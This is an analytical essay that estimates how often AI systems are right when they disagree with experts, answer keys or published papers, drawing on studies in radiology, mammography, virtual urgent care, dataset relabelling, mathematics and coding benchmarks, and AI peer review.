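The 0.7% (35 of 5,289) is the chance that a flag leads to a useful correction, not the AI's accuracy in disagreement. The reviewers were looking for misses that could change a patient's treatment, so they rejected real but unimportant findings along with false alarms, and the vendor's radiologist did not record reasons for the rejections. The software also never flagged a finding that the radiologist had reported and the AI had missed.

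Even that may be too low, because nobody rechecked the 5,242 cases that the vendor's radiologist dismissed. Someone who spends three seconds on each case and expects nearly all of them to be false could dismiss a few real findings.

Topff and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hwang and colleagues that included only X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal. The AI found 103 relevant abnormalities that the radiologists had missed and raised 591 false alarms, so it was right in 15% of these disagreements. A report that calls the whole X-ray normal is easy to compare with an AI's output, which may partly explain the higher figure.

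### What counts as a mismatch

Some mismatches come from the way radiologists write. If a report mentions "known extensive disease", a program that searches the text for nodules will find none and record a mismatch, although the radiologist saw the nodules. Topff and colleagues examined a random tenth of the flagged reports and found unspecific wording in 17.8% of them, which would come to about 940 of the 5,289. Even if vague wording caused all of those mismatches, more than four fifths of the flags would remain. Most of the flags must therefore have been either false alarms or real findings that the radiologist had left out as unimportant, and the study cannot separate the two.

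A strict definition of agreement can have a larger effect. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an FDA-cleared AI with the radiologists' reports on 650 consecutive CT scans. It counted a scan as concordant only if the AI and the report matched on the presence, number, size and location of the nodules, and only 104 did. The disagreement rate depends on which of these differences one considers important.

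| What counts as a disagreement | Scans | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference about any nodule | 546 | 84% |
| A difference about a nodule that could affect the patient's care | 340 | 52% |
| A difference about whether such a nodule was there at all | 180 | 28% |

Even the stricter categories may include some trivial differences. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues define nodules that could affect care as generally 6 millimetres or larger, but two of their published examples measure 4 and 2 millimetres.

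A thoracic radiologist with 21 years' experience reviewed the discrepant scans and agreed with the original report in all but two. Taken literally, the AI was right in 0.4% of its disagreements with the radiologists. The figure is low partly because the radiologists could see the AI's output when they wrote their reports. If the AI flagged a nodule that a radiologist had missed and the radiologist added it to the report, there was no longer a disagreement to review. In the remaining disagreements, the radiologist had either rejected the AI's answer or never looked at it.

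The other reason is that the adjudicator was asked whether a colleague's report contained a diagnostic error. In one published example, the AI measured a nodule at 8 millimetres and the report gave 5. An adjudicator who can see both numbers has little reason to call the 5 a diagnostic error. The AI was held to a stricter standard, because its measurement counted as wrong whenever it differed from the report the adjudicator had upheld. The study still gives good reason to distrust this AI's unaided nodule measurements, but it would be unwise to conclude that radiologists beat it 544 times out of 546.

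The disagreement rate also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual judgements. *Navigating the Spectrum* (Kromrey, Steiner et al., 2024) compared a commercial AI with radiologists on chest X-rays of 1,506 patients at a hospital in Greifswald, Germany. The AI and the radiologists disagreed about at least one of four diagnoses (fracture, nodule, pneumonia and fluid around the lung) in 42.9% of patients. When each diagnosis is counted separately, they disagreed on 803 of 6,024 judgements, or 13.3%.

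Both percentages compare the AI with the reports as they stood after a review. Two thoracic radiologists who knew the AI's answers had re-examined every mismatch and revised the reports where they thought it necessary, so any case in which they accepted the AI's finding counted as an agreement. Without the number of revisions, readers cannot work out how often the AI was right when it disagreed with the original reports.

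The Greifswald study better explains why the AI and radiologists disagreed. The AI reported 618 fractures, nodules and cases of pneumonia that the radiologists rejected, while the radiologists reported only 36 that the AI did not. For example, the AI mistook the edge of the shoulder blade for a fracture line and nipple shadows for nodules. For fluid around the lung, radiologists reported about 143 cases that the AI missed, while the AI reported about six that the radiologists rejected. Small amounts of fluid show up best in X-rays taken from the side, which the radiologists had, but the AI mainly used the front view.

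### Emergency X-rays with counts in both directions

Two studies of emergency X-rays provide enough information to calculate accuracy in disagreement. In *Assessment of a combined musculoskeletal and chest deep learning-based detection solution* (Parpaleix, Parsy and colleagues, 2023), emergency physicians at a French hospital read the X-rays of 1,772 patients, and a radiologist reported on them later, both without AI. The researchers then ran an AI on the same images. The emergency physicians had misread 172 cases (9.7%), and the AI was right in 155 of them (90%).

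The AI's accuracy in disagreement with the emergency physicians was 44%, much lower than this 90%. The 90% covers only the 172 cases in which the physician disagreed with the radiologist and was wrong, so the AI was right whenever it contradicted the physician. It was right in 155 of these cases. Across all cases, the AI was wrong in 211, and the physician was right in 194 of those. The AI and the physicians therefore disagreed in 349 cases (155 plus 194).

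Parpaleix and colleagues, whose lead author co-founded the company that makes the AI, conclude that its benefits outweigh its risks. They compare the 155 mistakes that the AI could have corrected with the 17 cases in which it made the same mistake as the physician. But in those 17 cases the AI would have changed nothing. It could have done harm in the 194 cases where it contradicted a physician who was right. Whether it would have done more good than harm depends on how many of those physicians would have changed their minds.

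The reference standard may have been biased against the AI. A senior radiologist settled the 190 cases in which the emergency physician and the radiologist disagreed, and overruled the radiologist in 18. Where the two agreed, the researchers assumed they were right without checking, as in discrepant resolution. The AI was judged wrong in 194 disagreements, and in at least 176 of them it had contradicted both doctors. If the doctors had both been wrong in just 20 of those cases, the AI's accuracy in disagreement would have been 50%.

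Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, compared the fracture detector BoneView with radiologists at a Budapest hospital in two periods. In November 2023 the radiologists had no access to the AI, and the researchers ran it afterwards on the stored images. In February 2024 the radiologists could choose to consult it. A musculoskeletal radiologist determined the correct answers.

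In February the AI found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the AI missed. These counts leave out false alarms. The AI was right on 1,075 of the 1,143 cases and the radiologists on 1,067, and they disagreed on 144. By the identity, the AI was right in 76 of those disagreements and the radiologists in 68. The AI's 76 include 19 cases in which a radiologist reported a fracture that was not there, and the radiologists' 68 include 31 in which the AI did so. The same calculation works for November, and the French study's published sensitivities and specificities give the equivalent counts.

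| | Disagreement rate | AI right in disagreements | AI right when only the AI reported a finding | AI right when only the doctor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French emergency physicians | 20% | 44% | 17% | 77% |
| Budapest radiologists without AI | 16% | 45% | 68% | 20% |
| Budapest radiologists with optional AI | 13% | 53% | 65% | 34% |

When the AI and the experts disagreed, the AI was right close to half the time in all three groups, but the two hospitals differed in which kind of disagreement it was more often right about. In France, the AI was usually wrong when it alone reported a finding, because it flagged 14% of the normal cases and only a third of the patients had anything to find. The pattern was reversed in Budapest, where the AI flagged only about 6% of the normal cases and about half of the cases were fractures, partly because the researchers counted each fracture as a separate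 case.

The rise from 45% to 53% in Budapest is not good evidence that access to the AI changed the disagreements. The 95% intervals run from 38% to 52% and from 45% to 61%, so chance could account for the difference. If the radiologists had used the AI well, the figure should have fallen, because they would have adopted its correct answers and the remaining disagreements would have been its mistakes. The hospital did not record when radiologists consulted the AI. The AI's own accuracy also rose between the two periods, from 90.7% to 94.1%. Gurabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI became more effective in routine use, but its output does not depend on whether a radiologist can see it, so the February cases may have been easier for it.

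The results here also depended on what counted as a case. BoneView sometimes drew one box around two neighbouring fractures, and the researchers counted this as a failure to tell them apart. When they asked only whether each patient had any fracture, the AI and the radiologists were equally accurate in February, at 96.5%, so each was right in half of their disagreements.

### Alerts after the radiologist has decided

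A hospital can also settle disagreements in time to affect the patient's care. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and each could choose whether to use AI software with a "safety net" feature. Radiologists who used the software initially judged each scan without knowing whether the AI had rated it highly suspicious. If they called a scan normal and the AI had rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, and they had to accept or reject the alert.

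This design records the radiologist's answer before the AI can influence it, and interrupts the radiologist only when the AI disagrees. At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women.

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Radiologists recalled the woman for more tests | 541 |
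| Tests confirmed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, and 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Among women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. AI-only flags were therefore much more reliable here than in the Singapore mammography data, which gave an estimate of about 1% after reweighting to a screening population. The main reason is probably the safety net's threshold, which the manufacturer set so that only about 1.5% of scans would trigger an alert. This prevents most false alarms but misses less obvious cancers.

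The 9% is a minimum, because nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had cancer. If all of them did, the AI was right in 61% of these disagreements. The true figure must be much nearer to 9%, but Eisemann and colleagues say that some rejected alerts may have been missed chances to find cancers early. They planned to investigate this with two to three years of follow-up.

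They also say that the radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. This may be slightly too strong, since two radiologists read every scan and the other one might have spotted some of them. But the 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women screened, which fits the overall results. Radiologists detected about one more cancer per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the control group (6.7 against 5.7), with a slightly lower recall rate. The radiologists were not randomly assigned to use the AI, and some preferred to use it for scans it had already labelled normal, so the researchers corrected for this statistically.

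The AI also labelled 59% of the scans in its group as normal, but 8,032 of these looked suspicious enough to at least one radiologist to be discussed with colleagues. These discussions led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. If a referral for discussion counts as a disagreement, the radiologist was right in 0.2% of these cases, and if only a recall counts, in 1%. Pooling the referrals with the 2,233 alerts would make the AI right in about 80% of all disagreements, assuming that the rejected alerts were all false. Nearly all the cases it got right would be healthy women whose scans a radiologist had wanted to discuss, so the 80% is of very little use in deciding whether to trust an alert. Ignoring the radiologists when the AI labelled a scan normal would have meant missing 20 cancers.

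Other screening programmes have placed the AI later in the process. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes using the AI as an extra reader after the usual two, to flag cases for further review. This also found additional cancers, most of them aggressive according to Eisemann and colleagues. The AI's flags go to a new reviewer, whereas the German safety net returns them to the radiologist who called the scan normal. That radiologist can reconsider on the spot but may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

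### Treatment advice in a virtual clinic

Disagreements over what to do for a patient are harder to settle than those over what a scan shows. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run with the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles. Patients answered about 25 questions in a chat, and an AI from K Health used the answers and their medical records to suggest a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video and could scroll down to read the AI's suggestions, but nobody recorded whether the physicians did so.

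The researchers counted the AI and the physician as agreeing on a visit only if they matched on the diagnosis group, the drug and dose, the types of test and any referral. The AI and the physician differed in 199 visits (43%). Two of four experienced physicians independently scored each case on a four-level scale from optimal to potentially harmful. If their scores were more than one level apart, a third joined them to discuss the case.

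Across all 461 visits, the adjudicators rated the AI's recommendations better in 20.8%, the physician's better in 11.3%, and the two equal in 67.9%. The AI therefore had the better rating in about 65% of the visits where the ratings differed. In the 111 disagreements where the ratings differed and at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful, the adjudicators rated the AI's better in 71 (64%) and the physician's better in 40.

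Ties make these results less decisive than they look. The ratings differed in about 148 visits, so in at least a quarter of the 199 disagreements, the adjudicators considered the two recommendations equally good or bad. The AI was better in at most 48% of the disagreements and the physician in at most 26%. When the physician and the AI disagreed, patients would usually have done at least as well with the AI's advice, but often no better.

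The AI's advantage was largest for urinary complaints, where adjudicators preferred it in 41% of visits and the physician in 9%. For respiratory complaints the split was 16% to 12%, and for vaginal complaints it was even. Adjudicators often preferred the AI because the physician had skipped a test, such as a urine culture for someone with repeated infections, or had prescribed antibiotics for a virus. They preferred the physician when the physician avoided an unnecessary emergency department referral or had information the AI lacked, either from the video or because the patient contradicted what they had written in the chat.

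Several features of the study favour the AI. The adjudicators could tell which recommendations came from it because the formats differed. They defined optimal care partly as following clinical guidelines, and K Health had built guideline rules into the AI, so physicians who departed from a guideline for a good but unstated reason would have lost points, although Zeltzer and colleagues did tell the adjudicators to consider the patient's circumstances. K Health also paid for the study, and its employees helped conduct the adjudication. The sample covered only types of complaint on which the AI had done well before, and left out 133 visits in which the AI was too unsure to give full recommendations.

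The adjudicators often disagreed with one another. They needed a third opinion in 114 of the 199 disagreements, compared with two of the 85 concordant visits they checked. A large share of these cases probably had no single right answer, as with disputes among physicians in general.

Because the physicians could see the AI's suggestions, their agreement with it does not show that either was right. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* makes the same point about another set of 102,059 virtual visits, in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Since they could see the list, this figure measures how often they agreed with the AI, not how accurate it was.

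### Disagreements without an outcome

Many hospital studies treat the doctor's report as the truth, so they count every disagreement as an AI error. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, ran an AI on all emergency chest X-rays at a hospital in Taipei for three months and hid its output from the clinicians, so the two sets of answers were independent. The AI reported a rib fracture in 1,357 cases where the radiologist's report did not, and the reverse happened in 148. The study counted all 1,505 disagreements, about 7% of the 20,908 patient visits, as AI errors.

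They checked 11 of the 1,357 cases against CT scans, and the AI was right in seven. They chose these cases because a CT scan was available and the case was clinically relevant, and patients who get a CT scan may be more likely to have a fracture. If the AI had been right at the same rate in all 1,357 cases, the radiologists would have missed more than 860 fractures, although their reports contained only 589. This is possible, since many rib fractures don't show up on ordinary X-rays, but 11 cases chosen this way are not enough to establish it. The CT scans establish only that the AI was right in at least seven of the 1,505 disagreements and wrong in at least four.

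Some of the disagreements may also have come from errors by the software that read the reports. Its labels matched those of human reviewers for 193 of 200 reports, an error rate of 3.5%, which is half the disagreement rate. About half of the reports in that sample described fractures, so the error rate on ordinary reports could differ.

Even a careful review can come too early to show who was right. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluates Google's mammography AI on 115,973 mammograms from the British National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI had flagged 54% of the cancers found by the end of that period, and the first radiologist to read each scan had flagged 44%. The AI had also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a normal result. A reviewer judging those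 alerts in the week of the screening could easily have dismissed them as false alarms.

Follow-up of the disputed cases would still not reveal errors that the AI and the radiologist both made. One of the published cases from Budapest is a small wrist fracture that neither noticed. The number of shared errors the researchers recorded can be calculated from the totals, because a shared error counts as an error for both sides but not as a disagreement. In November the AI made 109 errors and the radiologists 89, and they disagreed 182 times, so they shared eight errors, about as many as one would expect by chance. In February they made 68 and 76 errors and disagreed 144 times, so they shared none.

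If the AI and the radiologists had made errors independently, they would have shared four or five in February, and radiologists who could consult the AI should have been more likely to repeat its mistakes. One possible explanation for the smaller number of shared errors is that the expert who set the reference standard examined the disagreements more closely than the agreements. Gurabi and colleagues say that an expert reviewed the disagreements to refine the answers, but they do not describe a similar review of the agreements.

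The virtual urgent care study is unusual because it checked a sample of the visits in which the AI and the physician agreed. Its adjudicators judged both the AI's and the physician's recommendations inadequate or potentially harmful in about 25 of the 461 visits, or 5.4%. If the AI and the physician had failed independently, both would have failed in 2.9% of visits.

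## AI answers that contradict answer keys, labels and published papers

A test's answer key records what someone, often an expert, judged to be right. When an AI's answer differs from the key, it is marked wrong, but the AI is also disagreeing with whoever wrote the key. Researchers can re-examine these disagreements more easily than those in a hospital, because the question and the evidence for its answer are usually still available.

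To measure how often an AI is right when it disagrees with an answer key, researchers collect the items on which the two differ and ask people who have seen neither answer to judge them again. The researchers then count how often the key was wrong. On yes-or-no questions, this share is the AI's accuracy in disagreement. When more answers are possible, someone also has to check the AI's answer, because the AI and the key can both be wrong.

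### Four datasets re-examined in 2024

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, applied this method to four datasets for testing whether a text is factually consistent with a source. MNBM contains machine-written summaries, BEGIN contains chatbot replies based on a background passage, VitaminC contains claims to check against Wikipedia sentences, and PAWS contains pairs of sentences that may or may not be paraphrases. Each item has the label "consistent" or "inconsistent".

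The researchers drew 160 items from each dataset, 640 in all. The AI was an ensemble of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Each model judged every item under four differently worded prompts, and the ensemble's answer was the label with the higher average probability.

Two of the paper's authors then judged the disputed items again, separately and in random order, without seeing the original label or the AI's answer. They agreed on 75.7% of items at first and on 93.2% after discussing those on which they differed. Most of the changes (69.3%) were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one of them had spotted a contradiction that the other had missed.

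In one disputed item, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the chatbot replied, "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset labelled the reply inconsistent with the source, but the AI put the probability that it was consistent at 98%. The two authors agreed with the AI.

The paper gives the disagreement rate and the label error rate for each dataset. Multiplying both rates by 160 gives the counts below, and dividing the number of label errors by the number of disagreements gives the AI's accuracy in disagreement.

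| Dataset | Disagreements | Label wrong | AI wrong | AI's accuracy in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 63 | 27 | 36 | 43% |
| BEGIN (chatbot replies) | 55 | 34 | 21 | 62% |
| VitaminC (claims) | 28 | 13 | 15 | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 | 26 | 28% |
| All four | 182 | 84 | 98 | 46% |

Across all datasets, the AI disagreed with the original labels on 28% of the 640 items. The label was wrong in 46% of these disagreements (95% interval about 39% to 53%), so the AI and the labels were about equally reliable when they differed. The results for single datasets are less certain. For BEGIN, the only dataset on which the AI was right in most of the disagreements, the interval runs from 49% to 73%.

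When the AI disagrees with a dataset's labels, how often it is right depends on both the number of wrong labels and the number of mistakes the AI makes. MNBM had twice as many wrong labels as VitaminC, but the AI also made more than twice as many mistakes on it, so it was right in a similar share of disagreements on both.

These figures are less exact than they look. The authors had an interest in finding label errors, although hiding both answers limits how much that could bias them. They also judged 222 items, 40 more than the disagreement rates imply, perhaps because they included items where only some of the models or prompts produced an answer that differed from the label. After discussion, they still disagreed on about 15 of the 222. If all 15 were among the 182 disputes, settling them differently could change the 46% by up to eight percentage points.

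The 458 items where the AI and the label agreed kept their original labels. Mistakes shared by the AI and the label therefore stayed in the data, so the 13% label error rate (84 of 640) is a minimum.

Keeping those labels also affects the scores that Nahum and colleagues recalculated with the corrected data. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model they had trained on the original labels, fell from second place to eighth among nine models. Nahum and colleagues suggest it had learned the labels' mistakes, including a tendency to call texts inconsistent too often. But a label could change only where the ensemble had contradicted it. If DeBERTa-v3 was right on an item where GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had repeated a wrong label, that answer is still scored as a mistake. The comparison therefore favours models that make the same mistakes as the ensemble.

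The 46% also comes from GPT-4 and PaLM 2 in 2024, and both models have long been superseded. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes on these items, so its accuracy when it disagreed with the same labels would be higher.

### Whose judgement the labels record

Three trained annotators voted on each MNBM and BEGIN item, and five judged each PAWS pair. For VitaminC, people wrote claims to fit or contradict a given sentence, so the label was fixed when they wrote the claim. These people were not specialists of the kind that earlier sections compared with AI, so the 46% describes disagreements with trained annotators and can't be applied to disagreements with radiologists or mathematicians.

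Less careful labelling makes an AI look even better, because an AI that contradicts near-random answers will usually be right. Nahum and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label 400 of the items, and rejected 1,163 of their 2,363 submissions as careless or dishonest. Even the accepted answers agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance. Of the texts that all three workers called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels.

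### Disagreement at high confidence

The ensemble's accuracy in disagreement rose with its confidence, meaning the average probability it gave to its chosen label. When this exceeded 95%, more than two thirds of the labels it contradicted were wrong. Nahum and colleagues sorted the disputes by confidence into groups of roughly equal size. If they used five groups, as in their analysis of single models, the most confident group held about 36 disputes. The labels would then be wrong in at most about 41% of the remaining disputes, and the interval around two thirds would run from about 50% to 80%.

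The same trend appeared in each of the four models examined separately, but its strength varied. Confidence was a good guide for the small Llama 3 model and a weaker one for Mistral, so a 95% threshold used for one model needs checking before it is applied to another.

They repeated the test on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries that crowd workers and experts had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They again used crowd workers' ratings as the answer key, this time taking the median, and treated the experts' median as the truth. They counted a disagreement only when the AI, which now consisted of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, differed from the crowd by more than one point. In these disagreements, the AI's rating was closer to the experts' more often than the crowd's was, at every level of AI confidence, and its advantage grew with its confidence.

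Another experiment by Nahum and colleagues supports the link between the ensemble's confidence and label errors. They changed the labels in a separate training set wherever the ensemble was highly confident in the opposite label. Models trained on the changed labels scored up to 4% better, while changing the same number of labels at random did not help. This evidence is partly circular, though, because the researchers had also used the ensemble to choose which test labels to re-examine.

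### Professional fact-checkers against a newer AI

*NewsBench*, a more recent paper, uses labels from professionals. Its AI judge, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, checks factual claims in AI-written answers about the news and can search the web. On a test set of about 300 claims, the judge agreed with the experts 74% of the time.

In the fact-checker's review described earlier, the AI was either correct or raising a reasonable doubt in 60% of the claims that it had called false and the experts had called true. This is partly because the experts were instructed to answer "false" only when the evidence clearly contradicted a claim, and "true" in ambiguous cases. One disputed claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The claim is false if "all" is taken literally, but someone judging whether it is roughly right may accept it.

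The experts also disagreed with one another about how strictly to apply the standard. Their agreement on the test set was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 when they classified the types of source an answer cited. Many of the AI's disagreements with them probably came from the same uncertainty.

*NewsBench* also reports that about 85% of all the AI's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible, including those that the experts shared. This is consistent with the 60% only if the experts agreed with about five in eight of the AI's "false" verdicts. The 85% would help an editor decide whether to look at the AI's flags, but it isn't an accuracy in disagreement, because the experts shared most of the verdicts it covers.

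The review did not include claims that the AI had accepted and the experts had rejected, so the AI's overall accuracy when it disagrees with experts is unknown. The paper also doesn't mention hiding the AI's verdict from the fact-checker.

### Mathematics problems with wrong answers

Answer keys written by leading specialists can also contain many errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that an update released on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the original 350 problems, it corrected 135 and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected or removed 19 of 50.

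On 11 May, Epoch AI announced in a note in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review of all the problems had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

"Most" means that the AI's accuracy was above half on the problems it flagged, but Epoch AI doesn't report in its notes how many flags the human reviewers rejected. It also doesn't specify there whether the flags came from models solving the problems and getting different answers, or from models checking the written solutions for mistakes.

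A third of 350 is about 117, and the final number of faulty problems was 147. Even if every flag in May was valid, at least 30 faulty problems, a fifth of the total, were still unflagged. Either the human reviewers found them or the AI-assisted review found them later.

The errors had made AI systems look worse than they were. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a marketing firm, scores rose for all models after the correction, while their ranking stayed broadly the same. One would expect this if most of the wrong keys had caused correct answers to be marked wrong for every model.

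### Coding tests that reject working programs

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports. Its answer key is a set of automatic tests, and a model's program must pass all of them. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the faulty ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the benchmark's problems. The company ran its model o3 on each problem 64 times and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each of these, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

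In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct program did not need. For example, one set of tests checked for a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working program that used another name failed. In 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% is the share of audited problems with serious faults. It does not measure o3's accuracy when it disagrees with the tests, because a program can fail a faulty test and still be wrong for another reason. To measure that accuracy, engineers would have to judge the rejected programs themselves. The percentage also covers only problems that o3 found hard. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, and this is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

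A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so faulty problems could have caused most of the top model's failures.

OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to the news aggregator NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited that one too and found that about 30% of its 731 public tasks had faults serious enough to misrepresent a model's performance. The figure to compare this with is the 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified, because both are shares of a whole set of tasks. If OpenAI again started from tasks that models had failed, the 30% is also a minimum.

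OpenAI sells some of the models these tests measure, so it has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail. But the audit of SWE-bench Verified also found evidence against the models' scores, including those of OpenAI's own.

### Memorised answers and unexamined agreements

#### Models that have seen the key

The problems and fixes in SWE-bench Verified are public, and models may have learned them during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem, to see whether they could recall the solution. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

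GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced that setting. An AI that has memorized the answer key can therefore match it even where the key is unreasonable, so no disagreement occurs that would expose the fault.

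Nahum and colleagues argue that memorisation would hinder their search for label errors, since a model that had memorised the datasets would repeat the wrong labels instead of contradicting them. They are right that such a model would find fewer errors, but the effect on accuracy in disagreement is harder to predict, because the model would also make fewer mistakes where the labels are correct. Both kinds of disagreement would become rarer, and the AI could be right in a larger or smaller share of those that remain.

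#### Keys that are wrong in the AI's favour

Like discrepant resolution, an audit that examines only the answers marked wrong misses the mistakes that the AI and the key share. In an invented test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the key has 40 wrong answers. The AI repeats 15 of these and contradicts the other 25. It also gives 35 wrong answers where the key is right, so it disagrees with the key on 60 questions and appears to score 94%.

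An audit of the 60 mismatches finds that the key was wrong in 25, so the AI was right in 42% of its disagreements with the key. The audit raises the AI's score by 2.5 points, to 96.5%. The score should rise by only one point, to the AI's true accuracy of 95%, because 15 wrong answers that the AI shared with the key still count as correct.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified began with problems that o3 did not solve consistently, so it would tend to miss tests that were too lenient and passed faulty programs. Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath is less exposed to this bias because it covered the whole collection. Researchers who can't review everything could mix a random sample of agreed items into the disputed ones, so that judges couldn't assume every item was in dispute.

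Asking an AI whether a question has a fault is a poor substitute for such a sample. The Decoder's news article *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* describes SOOHAK, a set of mathematics problems that includes 99 with missing assumptions or contradictions. A model scored on these only if it identified the fault. The best model, GLM-5, did so on just under 50% of them, and the Qwen3 models on less than 3%. Giving models more computing time improved their results on the problems that had solutions, but did not improve their detection of faulty ones as much. Newer models may do better, but on these results a model's failure to object is little evidence that the question or its key is sound.

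### AI criticism of scientific papers

A scientific paper has no answer key, but a reviewer who criticises it is disagreeing with its expert authors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers on physics, biology, health and other sciences, all published in *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

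The AI systems worked from the manuscripts as they stood before peer review, and could read the supplementary files and code. They could search the web except for the publisher's site, where they might have found the published paper or its reviews. Each could make up to five criticisms per paper. For each criticism, a scientist in the same subfield judged whether the problem was real and clearly stated.

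| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct |
|---|---|
| Highest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% |

Most of the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct, but a larger share were wrong than for the best human reviewer. The scientists rated the AI reviewers' correct criticisms as more significant on average than the best human reviewer's. About 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of the best human reviewer's.

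Of the AI criticisms, 26% matched nothing that a human reviewer had raised. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, close to the 84.4% for criticisms that a human had also made. In hospitals, alerts that only the AI raised were correct far less often, in some cases less than 1% of the time. This is probably mainly because almost every manuscript has some weakness, whereas most X-rays show no missed disease. However, only 48% of the AI-only criticisms of manuscripts were correct, significant and well supported.

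These rates do not quite measure accuracy in disagreement, because the human reviewers had neither raised nor rejected these points. Authors might also readily accept a criticism that they had left something out. The rates cover only points on which an AI objected to a paper and leave out real problems that no AI raised, so they don't show how often an AI is right to accept a paper's claims.

The scientists knew which reviews came from AI, since they had to compare the AI reviewers with the human ones. Two of them independently rated 908 of the criticisms and disagreed about whether 14.2% were correct. That is nearly as large as the share of AI criticisms judged incorrect, so another judge would have accepted some of the criticisms marked incorrect and rejected some of those marked correct.

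Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from limited knowledge of a subfield's accepted methods, from losing track of material in long papers and their supplements, or from exaggerating minor issues. An author who replies to an AI's objection that the method is standard in the field, or who points to a passage in the supplement, may therefore well be right.

Other criticisms come with evidence that anyone can check. One AI, criticizing a paper on simulating molecules, quoted the line of the paper's code that solved the central equation and noted that the code had no protection against a particular kind of numerical failure. It reported that a small test had triggered the failure, and readers can run the same test themselves.

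Three AI reviewers that object to the same analysis shouldn't count as three independent opinions. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism in about 21% of the pairs they compared, while two human reviewers did so in about 3%.

The rates for manuscripts are also probably too high for published papers, because reviewers have already found some of the errors and authors have corrected them. When errors are rarer, a larger share of the AI's reports will be false alarms, as in cancer screening.

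## Overrides and forecasts checked against recorded outcomes

Recorded outcomes can settle some disagreements between AI and experts, whereas a scientist has to judge whether an AI's criticism of a paper is correct. If a bail judge releases a defendant whom an algorithm rated dangerous, researchers can check whether the defendant returned to court. If a language model gives an event a 70% chance and a betting market gives it 40%, they can check whether the event happened. Using outcomes avoids mistakes that adjudicators share with the experts. Researchers can also use years of existing court or company records instead of paying specialists to review cases.

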